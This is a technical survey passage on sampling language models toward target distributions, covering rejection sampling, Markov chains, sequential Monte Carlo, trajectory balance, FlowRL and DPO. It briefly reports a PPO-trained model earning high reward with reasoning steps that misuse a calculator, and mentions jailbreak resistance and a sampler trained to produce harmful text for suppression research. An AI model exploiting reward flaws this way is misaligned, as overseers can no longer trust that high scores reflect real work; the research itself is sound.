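The number of draws needed for exact rejection depends on the largest value of p/q, but an approximate sampler often needs far fewer. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy study how closely one can match the target by choosing one of n samples from the proposal. If we know only that the target's f-divergence from the proposal is at most D, the smallest total variation distance achievable in the worst case is D/f′(n), up to logarithmic factors. For the chi-squared divergence, this distance is proportional to D/n, so halving it requires twice as many samples. For KL(p‖q), it is proportional to D/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of samples.

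Filtered targets are much easier to sample from than this worst case. The ratio of target probability to base-model probability is the same for every passing text, so the sampler only has to find one. If a draw from the base model passes with probability Z, the chance that n draws all fail is (1 − Z)ⁿ, and about 4.6/Z draws reduce it to 1%.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to choosing answers with a reward model. The paper measures computation by the number of candidates drawn from the base model, and it describes a desired distribution p by its coverage coefficient, the average of p(y)/a(y) over samples from p. For a filtered target, the coefficient is 1/Z, which equals the average number of draws per accepted answer. For the half-and-half target, the coefficient is 1.56, while the largest value of p(y)/a(y) is 2.5.

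They prove that the common method of taking the highest-scoring of N candidates is optimal only if N is well chosen and a strict form of coverage holds, which limits the largest ratio. Their alternative uses approximate rejection sampling with a chi-squared penalty and requires only the average ratio to be small. They prove that it uses a nearly optimal number of samples.

However, drawing more samples can't make up for a poor reward model. On some problems, every method loses at least ¼ε√C in true reward, where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on base-model answers. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, that loss is at least 0.125.

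### Markov chains over texts

A Markov chain sampler keeps one current text and changes it repeatedly. In the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the sampler proposes a new text y′ with probability q(y′|y) and moves to it with probability

min(1, P(y′)q(y|y′) / (P(y)q(y′|y)))

Otherwise the chain stays at y. Z cancels from the ratio, and the rule needs no threshold. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions that ensure convergence to the target. The chain must be able to reach every text from any starting point, and a chain that already follows the target must continue to do so. The acceptance rule guarantees the second condition, but the first depends on the proposal.

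Many samplers for text change one token at a time, which can violate the first condition. Under the earlier target, which gives 00 and 11 probability 0.5 each, a single-token edit of 00 produces 01 or 10. Both have probability zero, so the chain never leaves 00. Real texts have similar barriers. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of turning "How are you?" into "How art thou?", which requires passing through the ungrammatical "How art you?".

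Their sampler instead prompts a language model to rewrite the whole text at each step. They tested it on a target they could also sample from exactly, a LLaMA model's paraphrases of one sentence. Ten rewrites brought the samples' average log-probability closer to that of exact samples than 130 single-token edits did. But the rewriting model often returned the text unchanged, so they altered the acceptance rule to favour real edits, and the sampler is no longer guaranteed to converge.

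Other samplers use gradients to choose promising edits. Du and colleagues show that three earlier samplers of this kind do not converge to their stated targets, and that corrected versions generally produce more fluent text that better satisfies the constraints.

Even a correct chain may need an impractical number of steps, and it is hard to tell when it has run long enough. The usual checks compare the variances and correlations of numerical variables, but Eikema notes that texts have no such variables. There is also no practical way to calculate the probability that a chain ends at a given text, so a developer can't estimate the chain's KL divergence from the target, as they can with quasi-rejection. Researchers therefore use fluency and diversity scores instead.

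Eikema's comparison shows how these scores can mislead. Each sampler used about 1,000 steps or draws per text to make GPT-2 include the word "amazing". The token-editing chain used BERT, an older language model, to suggest insertions and replacements. The whole-text chain and quasi-rejection drew proposals from the same trained model. Both chains restarted for every sample. Lower perplexity means GPT-2 assigns the texts higher probability, and lower self-BLEU means the texts share fewer phrases.

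| Sampler | Contain "amazing" | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 62.9% | 61.7 | 85.8 | 0.67 |
| Token-editing chain | 100% | 58.7 | 87.6 | at least 0.28 |
| Whole-text chain | 100% | 63.4 | 86.7 | at least 0.01 |
| Quasi-rejection | 100% | 62.8 | 86.6 | 0.01 |

The token-editing chain had the best perplexity and nearly the same diversity as the others, but it was far from the target. Eikema detected this by counting texts with a line break. If two distributions differ by 0.28 in the probability that a text contains a line break, their total variation distance is at least 0.28. BERT's vocabulary has no line break, so the chain probably could not add any, in which case running it longer would not have helped.

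The same test found no large error in the whole-text chain, but a lower bound of 0.01 on the error does not show that the chain is accurate. The chain may be as good as quasi-rejection, but these measurements cannot establish whether it is.

Repetition is another problem for chains that continue from one sample to the next. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) reports a preliminary run in which a token-editing chain for scientists' biographies returned the same text 1,000 times.

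### Training followed by a filter

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) combines training with rejection. Its method, GUARD, trains a model π towards the filtered target with DPG, then draws from π until an answer passes the test.

Training alone cannot guarantee a hard constraint, because softmax gives every token some probability. Blocking a forbidden word whenever the model is about to write it would enforce the constraint, but it wouldn't reproduce the filtered target. If the word is "malaria", the target also makes openings such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less common, since they often lead to that word, while blocking leaves them as frequent as before.

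Kim and colleagues prove that no general solution exists, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Checking a given choice is fast, but under the conjecture no fast method can always tell whether a satisfying choice exists.

1. Let the base model write puzzles followed by proposed solutions, some right and some wrong.
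2. Let the test accept a text only if its solution is right. The filtered target then contains exactly the puzzles that have a solution.
3. Suppose an autoregressive model had the same set of possible outputs and could compute each next-token probability quickly.
4. Multiplying its token probabilities over a puzzle would give a positive number if the puzzle has a solution and zero if it doesn't. This would be a fast method for deciding every such puzzle, which contradicts the conjecture.

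The theorem concerns exact matches in a constructed case. It does not show that a simple word constraint is impossible to match exactly, although Kim and colleagues know of no way to do so. It also does not limit how close an approximation can be.

Forward KL limits both the cost and the error of the combined method. As shown earlier, if a share s of the model's outputs pass and π₊ is the distribution of those outputs, then

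KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖π₊) + log(1/s)

Now s is the acceptance rate. Neither term can be negative, so the average number of draws, 1/s, is at most exp(KL(p‖π)), and the filtered output's divergence from the target is at most KL(p‖π). A high acceptance rate alone would not guarantee that the output is close to the target, because filtering can't restore answers that the model has stopped giving.

In one experiment, Gemma-2B generated 30-token texts that had to contain "amazing". In the other, a GPT-2 model continued stories with a sad opening and had to end them with a sentence that a classifier scored as highly positive.

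| Task | Acceptance, base model | Acceptance, GUARD | Draws per text, base model | Draws per text, GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.0023 | 0.416 | 435 | 2.4 |
| Happy ending | 0.005 | 0.306 | 200 | 3.3 |

For the first task, training used 800,000 samples. Counting only samples, it pays for itself after about 1,850 texts.

Prompting the model to include "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, but the prompted model put the word near the start and its texts were more alike. The average similarity between texts was 0.488 after prompting and filtering, compared with 0.372 for DPG and 0.365 for the exact target. Kim and colleagues still found the prompt useful for starting the training. They first fine-tuned the model on prompted texts that passed the filter, so that DPG could skip the early phase in which almost every sample fails.

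They describe the result as almost preserving the ideal distribution. For "amazing", however, the remaining KL(p‖π₊) was 0.633, and Pinsker's inequality then allows a total variation distance of up to 0.56. The similarity scores suggest a closer match, but indirect measures of this kind were misleading in the comparison of Markov chains.

Quasi-rejection can reduce the remaining error, but this takes more draws. Kim and colleagues started from a deliberately poor proposal, grouped texts by the position of "amazing", and measured the KL divergence between the histograms. Halving the divergence took 1.36 times as many draws with quasi-rejection and 10 times as many with a whole-text Markov chain. Reducing it by 90% took almost 10 and 50 times as many, respectively.

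The guarantee is only that outputs pass the test the developer wrote. Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD to enforce safety rules and resist jailbreaks. For those uses, the test would usually be a fallible classifier, and any harmful answer it misclassified as safe would still reach the user.

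## Sequential Monte Carlo and trained samplers for reward-tilted targets

Rejection sampling must generate a whole text before it can be accepted or rejected, even when the opening has already ruined the answer. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) generates many texts in parallel, dropping unpromising ones along the way and replacing them with copies of promising ones. This requires estimating how promising an unfinished text is, which is hard when the reward applies only to finished texts.

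### The value of an unfinished text

Write the target's score as P(y) = a(y)φ(y), where φ is called the potential. For the tilted target, φ(y) is exp(r(y)/β). The rule given earlier for choosing token t after a beginning h, under a filtered target, has the same form for any potential:

p(t|h) = a(t|h) × ψ*(h, t)/ψ*(h)

Here ψ*(h) is the average of φ over all the ways the base model might complete h. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call ψ* the optimal twist function. It equals φ for a finished text and Z for an empty one. In between, each value is an average of the values one token later:

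ψ*(h) = Σ a(t|h) ψ*(h, t)

Take answers of two tokens, each 0 or 1. The base model starts with 0 80% of the time. Its second token is 1 with probability 0.1 after a 0 and 0.6 after a 1. Answers that end in 1 earn a reward of 1, and β is 0.434, so φ is 10 for those answers and 1 for the others. Working backwards:

ψ*(0) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

ψ*(1) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4

Z = 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 2.8

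Under the target, about 46% of answers therefore start with 1 (0.2 × 6.4/2.8), even though the first token earns no reward by itself. A sampler that applies the reward only at the last token chooses 1 as the first token 20% of the time.

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Target | 0.257 | 0.286 | 0.029 | 0.429 | 0.71 |
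| Reward applied at last token only | 0.379 | 0.421 | 0.013 | 0.188 | 0.61 |

For real texts, nobody can average over all completions, so a sampler has to use an approximate twist ψ.

In reinforcement learning, β times the log of the optimal twist, β log ψ*(h), is known as the soft value of h. It lies between the average and the highest reward among h's completions. In the example, the soft values of 0 and 1 are 0.28 and 0.81, and their average rewards are 0.1 and 0.6.

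### Extend, weight, resample

SMC keeps K partial texts and repeats these steps for each token:

1. Extend every text by a token t drawn from a proposal q(t|h).
2. Give each text the weight (a(t|h)/q(t|h)) × ψ(h, t)/ψ(h). At the last token, use φ in place of ψ(h, t).
3. Draw K texts with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and continue from those.

After the last token, the program skips step 3 and uses the weights to choose a finished text. The estimate of Z is the product of the average weights from all the steps.

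With ten texts, the base model as the proposal, the optimal twists, and the twist of the empty text set to 1, a typical first step gives eight texts that start with 0 and two that start with 1. Each text that starts with 0 has weight 1.9 and each that starts with 1 has weight 6.4, so the average over the ten texts is 2.8. Resampling raises the number that start with 1 from 2 to an expected 4.6. At the second step, the weights range from 0.16 for 10 to 5.26 for 01, and their expected average is 1. The estimate of Z is the product of the two averages, or about 2.8.

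The estimate of Z is unbiased even when the twists are wrong, because each twist multiplies the weight at one step and divides it at the next. Without resampling, the twists cancel completely, leaving simple importance sampling. Wrong twists still make the estimate noisy, and with a limited number of texts they can make the sampler miss part of the target.

A better proposal also uses the twists, choosing each token in proportion to a(t|h)ψ(h, t). Zhao and colleagues prove that this minimizes the variance of the next weight. With optimal twists, the proposal samples exactly from the target, so a single text is enough. This proposal requires the twist network to score the whole vocabulary at once. A separate reward model can't practically do that at the last token, so the proposal uses a learned approximation to φ there, and the weight corrects for the difference.

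### Learning the twists

The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, contrastive twist learning, uses forward KL. For each length, it compares the target's distribution over beginnings, p(h), with the twisted distribution πψ(h), which is proportional to a(h)ψ(h), and minimizes the sum of KL(p‖πψ) over all lengths. The direction that lowers each term fastest is

(average of ∇log ψ(h) over p) − (average of ∇log ψ(h) over πψ)

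Training therefore raises the twist of beginnings that lead to good texts and lowers it for those that the twisted distribution produces too often. When exact target samples are unavailable, the program weights finished texts by the true potential, which reintroduces the difficulties of importance sampling.

Zhao and colleagues choose forward KL because an early mistake can permanently remove a good beginning from a run. In the two-token example, suppose the twist for 1 were 0.1 instead of 6.4. Starting from the same eight 0s and two 1s, resampling would eliminate every text that starts with 1 in about 88% of runs. Any that survived would get weights of up to 100, which keeps the estimate of Z correct on average, but most runs would miss the texts that make up 46% of the target.

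### Bounds on log Z in both directions

Earlier we saw a model that gave two equally good answers probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and whose estimated divergence from the target was exactly zero because the sample missed the second answer. Two bounds on log Z can expose such a failure. With a single sample and no resampling, they follow from the definition of KL:

average of log(P(y)/π(y)) over the model's samples = log Z − KL(π‖p)

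average of log(P(y)/π(y)) over the target's samples = log Z + KL(p‖π)

Samples from the model give a lower bound on log Z that is too low by the reverse KL, and samples from the target give an upper bound that is too high by the forward KL.

Zhao and colleagues extend both bounds to SMC. The lower bound is the average logarithm of the estimated Z over ordinary runs. For the upper bound, they place one exact target sample among the K texts and keep it through every resampling step. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows. At any K, the gap between them is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the target and the distribution of the sampler's output.

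In the two-answer example, with 100 samples and no resampling, the lower and upper bounds on log Z average −0.46 and 0.65, while its true value is 0. The gap between the bounds shows that something is wrong, but computing the upper bound requires exact samples from the target. One may not be enough, since half the time it would be the answer the model already gives.

Exact samples are easy to get in some tasks. If the base model generates 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from its distribution over what precedes the last 10. Zhao and colleagues used this for an infilling task with 2,000 different endings. They used rejection sampling to get exact samples for the other two tasks, in which a 33-million-parameter story model generated text that a classifier judged toxic and GPT-2 Medium generated one-star product reviews. The table gives values in nats for the twist-based proposal,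 DPG and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that here minimized reverse KL.

| Task | Divergence | Contrastive twists | DPG | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | KL(π‖p) | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| | KL(p‖π) | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| One-star reviews | KL(π‖p) | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| | KL(p‖π) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Infilling | KL(π‖p) | 23.93 | 13.27 | 19.37 |
| | KL(p‖π) | 8.87 | 4.90 | 14.07 |

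On toxic stories, PPO had the best reverse KL, which it minimizes, and the worst forward KL, as we would expect if it gave too little probability to part of the target. Measuring only reverse KL would have hidden the shortfall in forward KL, though it is just 0.2 nats. The other tasks are weaker evidence about the effect of KL direction, because PPO also had a worse reverse KL than DPG. For infilling, DPG learned from exact target samples, while PPO learned only from its own samples. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact target samples are available and contrastive twists when they are not.

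A harder test targeted stories that the classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding exact samples could take hundreds of thousands of base-model draws, and importance sampling from the base model usually found none. Resampling with learned twists eventually made the bounds tight. The twist-based proposal needed far fewer texts to do the same, and adding resampling to it made no visible difference. Most of the gain in efficiency therefore came from using a trained proposal, which DPG also provides.

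### Twists from program checks

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows how to steer text without learned twists, with about as much computation as beam search. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to code and other formal languages, where a program can check unfinished output.

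Developers commonly block every token that would break a grammar, which distorts the target just as blocking a forbidden word does. Loula and colleagues keep the blocking as a proposal and correct for it with weights. They also run slower checks on partial outputs, such as executing the finished lines of a program on a test case, and resample according to the results. The table shows scores with ten parallel texts, measured as accuracy for every task except molecules, where the score measures drug-likeness.

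| Task | Base model | Grammar blocking | All checks, no resampling | Full SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a goal for a planner | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.404 | 0.577 |
| Data-science code in Python | 0.213 | not used | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.618 | 0.620 |

Resampling helped on every task except database queries. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Loula and colleagues also estimated reverse KL to the target, up to a constant, on one representative problem per task. Methods that corrected for blocking came closer to the target. This somewhat supports their view that better sampling explains the higher scores, although one problem per task is a small sample.

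### Agents that developers cannot retrain

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies SMC to models that developers can reach only through a company's interface. Such a model usually doesn't reveal its token probabilities, but they cancel from the weights when the model itself is the proposal. Each SMC step is a step in an environment, such as a click in a web shop, instead of a token. The method runs 15 attempts in parallel and drops or copies them based on future reward, as predicted by a smaller language model trained on past attempts.

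The training departs from the theory by using the average future reward as the prediction target instead of the soft value. When β is small, this can remove too many attempts. If the potential in the two-token example were a million for correct answers, the optimal twist for 1 would be 6 times the twist for 0. If the twists were computed from average rewards, the twist for 1 would be 1,000 times the twist for 0.

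The table compares Agentic Monte Carlo (AMC) with running 15 independent attempts and keeping the best.

| Environment | Model | Best of 15 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| Science experiments | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting game | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

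GPT-5.1 did worse with AMC on the crafting game. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1's short, confident attempts gave the value model too little variety to learn from, so it dropped good attempts. Contrastive twist learning is meant to avoid this kind of early mistake.

AMC can save money when used with a cheaper model. On science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini with AMC scored 0.673 for $0.06, while the best of 15 attempts by GPT-5.1 scored 0.533 for $0.18.

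With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, AMC also beat published GRPO results once it used 25 attempts. The comparison probably favours AMC, because AMC uses the environment's own reward to pick its best attempt. This selection also means that the final output is not a sample from the tilted target. As used here, AMC is a search method, and its scores are weak evidence of how well it matches a distribution.

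### Trajectory balance

SMC needs many parallel texts for every answer. A developer can instead spend the computation once, by training a model to sample from the target directly, which researchers call amortized inference. DPG does this with importance weights. Trajectory balance does it with a squared error:

L(y) = ½ (log Zθ + log π(y) − log P(y))²

Zθ is a learned estimate of Z. The loss comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a family of methods for sampling objects such as molecules in proportion to a reward.

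If the loss is zero for every text, then π(y) = P(y)/Zθ, so the model matches the target. This holds for any source of training texts that can produce every text with nonzero probability under the target. A developer can therefore reuse old samples or add good answers from other sources without importance weights.

When the texts are fresh samples from the model, the gradient of L averages to the gradient of KL(π‖p), so trajectory balance is another way to minimize reverse KL and has the same weak push towards answers the model gives too little probability. With other samples, the loss does not correspond to reverse KL. In the earlier example, where the model gives the second of two equally likely answers a probability of 0.01, the push on that answer's score was 0.045 under reverse KL. The push is 1.94 under trajectory balance with a known Z if the training data contain both answers equally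 often.

The data still have to include the missing answer. If they contain only the first answer, the loss can reach zero while Zθ is about half its true value and the second answer still has probability 0.01.

In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained language models with a variant that applies the squared error to every stretch of a text. In one test, they asked a 6-billion-parameter model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Training reduced the KL divergence of its answers from the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. PPO taught the model to give valid numbers, but it still gave some much more often than others, as we would expect when every valid number earns the same reward.

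A harder task was arithmetic with a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time. The target was the base model's distribution over working steps, given the question and the correct answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
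| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The PPO-trained model produced reasoning steps that earned high rewards but did not call the calculator correctly. Hu and colleagues argue that matching the whole distribution protects a model from such flaws in the reward. But a model that matched the target exactly would also produce these faulty steps, in proportion to their reward. The training data may explain part of the difference, because Hu and colleagues put 50 worked solutions into the GFlowNet's store of past samples, whereas PPO normally learns only from what the model generates.

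GFlowNet training's advantage over supervised fine-tuning also depended on having little data. In classifying film reviews as subjective or objective, it reached 81.1% accuracy with 20 labelled examples, compared with 69.1% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was ahead, 89.7% to 87.7%.

### FlowRL

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) apply trajectory balance to long mathematical reasoning and describe it as matching a reward distribution instead of maximizing reward. They chose reverse KL because they can sample from the model but not from the target. KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes the same divergence, so FlowRL's results are not evidence for forward KL.

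Their final loss also has a different target. Whole-text log-probabilities made training unstable for answers of up to 8,000 tokens, so they divided them by the answer's length |y|. The loss is zero when

π(y) = a(y) exp(|y| (15 r̂(y) − log Zθ))

where r̂ is the reward after GRPO's normalization within each group. The length now multiplies the reward. Suppose half the base model's answers are wrong, a quarter are correct and 500 tokens long, and a quarter are correct and 2,000 tokens long. The tilted target keeps the two kinds of correct answer equally common. If we hold the normalized rewards fixed, FlowRL's target makes the long ones 68% of the total and practically eliminates the wrong ones.

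The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts, in percent, for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 24.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.6 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| MATH-500 | 52.5 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Minerva | 27.0 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 38.2 |
| Olympiad | 21.4 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 51.8 |
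| Average | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO and 32.0% for PPO. FlowRL scored below PPO on AIME 2024 and below both baselines on AMC 2023. GRPO made the model worse on Minerva, so weak baselines may account for some of FlowRL's lead. FlowRL also led on three programming benchmarks, with a Codeforces rating of 1,549 against 1,403 for PPO.

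GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of solutions to AIME problems and gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score. The experiments don't show whether this difference comes from the squared loss, the length normalization or the reward scale. FlowRL weights old samples by a clipped importance ratio. In theory, trajectory balance doesn't need these weights because it has the right optimum for any data source. But removing them in an ablation lowered the smaller FlowRL model's average score from 35.6% to 26.7%, so having the right optimum evidently doesn't guarantee good training on old data.

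### Forward KL without importance weights

Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, replace the squared error with other losses. Let Δ = log(π(y)/p(y)). For each f-divergence, they construct a loss on Δ whose gradient on fresh samples is that of the divergence, and whose minimum on other samples is still the target. For forward KL, the loss is

e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1

Its slope is 1 − p(y)/π(y), the negative of DPG's pseudo-reward with a baseline. The update is therefore the same as DPG's on fresh samples, and it needs no importance weight on old ones.

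The squared-error loss is the same whether the model makes a text too rare or too common by a given factor. For a factor of 100, it is 10.6 either way, while the forward-KL loss is 94 if the text is too rare and 3.6 if it is too common.

In a grid world with a reward in each corner, this loss found all four corners faster than trajectory balance. But its exponential term makes it hard to use on large problems. To keep training stable when generating molecules, Fawkes and Hartford needed divergences much closer to reverse KL. On the α scale of α-DPG, where α = 1 is reverse KL, training at 0.75 gave more varied molecules than trajectory balance, while 1.2 led to collapse. Raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave the best combination of variety and reward. Kruszewski and colleagues had proposed a similar schedule for theorem proving but had not tested it.

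Fawkes and Hartford also trained language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using answers that were 50 updates old. The version labeled forward KL kept outputs more varied but earned somewhat less reward. However, these runs used a milder loss than forward KL, because they multiply Δ by the penalty weight β before applying the loss, to prevent overflow. The slope then becomes 1 − (p(y)/π(y))^β, which on fresh samples gives the gradient of the divergence with α = 1 − β. At β = 0.005, a value they use to illustrate the overflow, α would be 0.995.

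### Sampling bad outputs in order to suppress them

Developers can also train a sampler to find outputs they want to prevent. As reinforcement learning makes bad outputs rarer, the model gets fewer chances to learn from them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model q towards a target proportional to π(y) exp(−r(y)/β). This target favours low-reward texts that the main model might still write. The main model then continues ordinary reinforcement learning while also lowering the probability of these texts.

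They fit q by forward KL, using a version of contrastive twist learning, because q should cover as many kinds of bad output as possible. They add that a model meant to give good answers may need only one or a few modes, which would weaken the case for forward KL there.

If q's samples carry exact importance weights, the average update is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

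r(y) − c exp(−r(y)/β)/Z

where c sets the strength of the extra term and Z normalizes the low-reward target. The second model doesn't change what the main model is trained to do on average. It supplies more examples of rare failures, which makes the update less noisy.

In a small test with two-token outputs, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the probability of offensive words exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning soon stopped reducing this probability, while RePULSe reduced it much further with almost the same average reward. They then tested models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters on a mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between average performance and the rate of very low-reward answers, although it made half as many updates to the main model as the baselines. It seemed to resist an automated attack better, but that test used only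 ten prompts.

These runs used strong KL penalties and were close to convergence. With weaker penalties, RePULSe performed much worse than baselines that made twice as many updates. It may also help less with models that already behave well, since q then has few bad outputs to learn from. Because q is trained to produce harmful text, it could also do damage if someone stole or released it.

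## Forward KL in learning from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on labellers' choices between pairs of responses, without using a separate reward model or sampling from the language model during training. Several papers describe DPO as a forward-KL method. This description is exactly true for the distribution of labels, but it holds for the distribution of responses only under strong conditions.

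### From the tilted target to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the tilted target of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, p(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(p(y)/a(y)) + β log Z

They combine this with the usual formula for labellers' choices, σ(r(y) − r(y′)), which is called the Bradley–Terry model. As Zeng and colleagues explain, this formula follows if the labeller perceives each reward with an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution and picks the larger. The term β log Z, which nobody can compute, cancels from the difference. Replacing the unknown target p with the model π gives the margin

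m = β log(π(y₊)/a(y₊)) − β log(π(y₋)/a(y₋))

where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m).

In the four-answer question, the base model gives B a probability of 0.30 and C 0.15. If B's reward is one point higher than C's, labellers choose B 73% of the time, and the average loss is lowest when m = 1. At β = 0.5, this requires π(B)/π(C) = 2 × e², or about 14.8, which is the same ratio as in the tilted target.

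The gradient raises log π(y₊) and lowers log π(y₋), with weight βσ(−m). This weight is largest for pairs that the model orders wrongly and close to zero for pairs that it orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

### A forward KL over labels

Suppose labellers compare the same two responses many times. The average DPO loss is then the cross-entropy from the true label probabilities to the model's, which differs from a KL divergence only by a constant:

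KL(true label distribution ‖ model's label distribution)

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) derives this for reward models, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) derives it for DPO. For DPO, the total is a sum over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. It is a forward KL because the true distribution comes first, although Gopalan and colleagues call it reverse.

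Under ideal conditions, matching the labels also determines a distribution over responses. Dumoulin and colleagues assume that a labeller has an implicit preference distribution over responses and chooses between two responses in proportion to their probabilities. If every pair has some chance of appearing, the best-fitting reward r makes exp(r(y)) proportional to the labeller's probability of y. In a simulation with about 33,000 comparisons of numbers between −10 and 10, a small network closely recovered a two-peaked distribution. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) extends this idea to more flexible density models, outside language modelling.

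When the model can't represent the right distribution over responses, minimizing a forward KL over labels and minimizing one over responses can move the model in opposite directions. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The base model gives them equal probability. The trained model has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Almost all the comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst. To match those labels, DPO has to raise θ, which makes the best response less likely.

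At β = 1, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9% and the average reward from 2.0 to about 1.85. Minimizing forward KL from the tilted target to the same restricted model would raise them to 57% and 2.28. The failure comes from weighting by pair counts, which a forward KL over responses does not do. Noise is not the cause, because the failure persists with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to compensate for the model's limits.

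### From pairs to several candidates

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, connect DPO to a forward KL over responses by generalizing it from two responses to K. They draw K candidates from the base model, score them with a reward model, and define two distributions over the candidates:

- the target shares, tᵢ ∝ exp(r(yᵢ)/βᵣ)
- the model shares, sᵢ ∝ (π(yᵢ)/a(yᵢ))^βπ

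The product βᵣβπ equals the usual β. The generalized DPO loss is the cross-entropy from t to s, so minimizing it minimizes KL(t‖s). Ji and colleagues prove that, as K goes to infinity, its gradient approaches that of a forward KL over all responses. Their method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), minimizes the reverse divergence KL(s‖t) on the same candidates, and its gradient approaches that of KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

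They expect the forward version to average over modes. For example, a letter might have three candidate replies: one formal, one casual, and one that mixes the two tones awkwardly. The base model writes them equally often. Labellers like the formal and casual replies equally and dislike the mixed one, so the target shares are 0.49 for formal, 0.49 for casual and 0.02 for mixed. The trained model can only adjust its overall tone, with probabilities proportional to e^θ for formal, 1 for mixed and e^(−θ) for casual. All values in the table use βᵣ = βπ = 1.

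| | Formal | Mixed | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Forward KL on three candidates | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reverse KL on three candidates (one of two equal optima) | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| DPO, comparing only formal and mixed replies | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The forward fit gives a third of its probability to a reply that labellers dislike, because any change in tone would make one of the good replies rarer. The reverse fit gives the casual reply almost no probability. DPO on pairs matches the forward fit when all three pairs are equally common. But when the data contain only comparisons between formal and mixed replies, DPO gives the casual reply almost no probability, which a forward KL over responses would not do.

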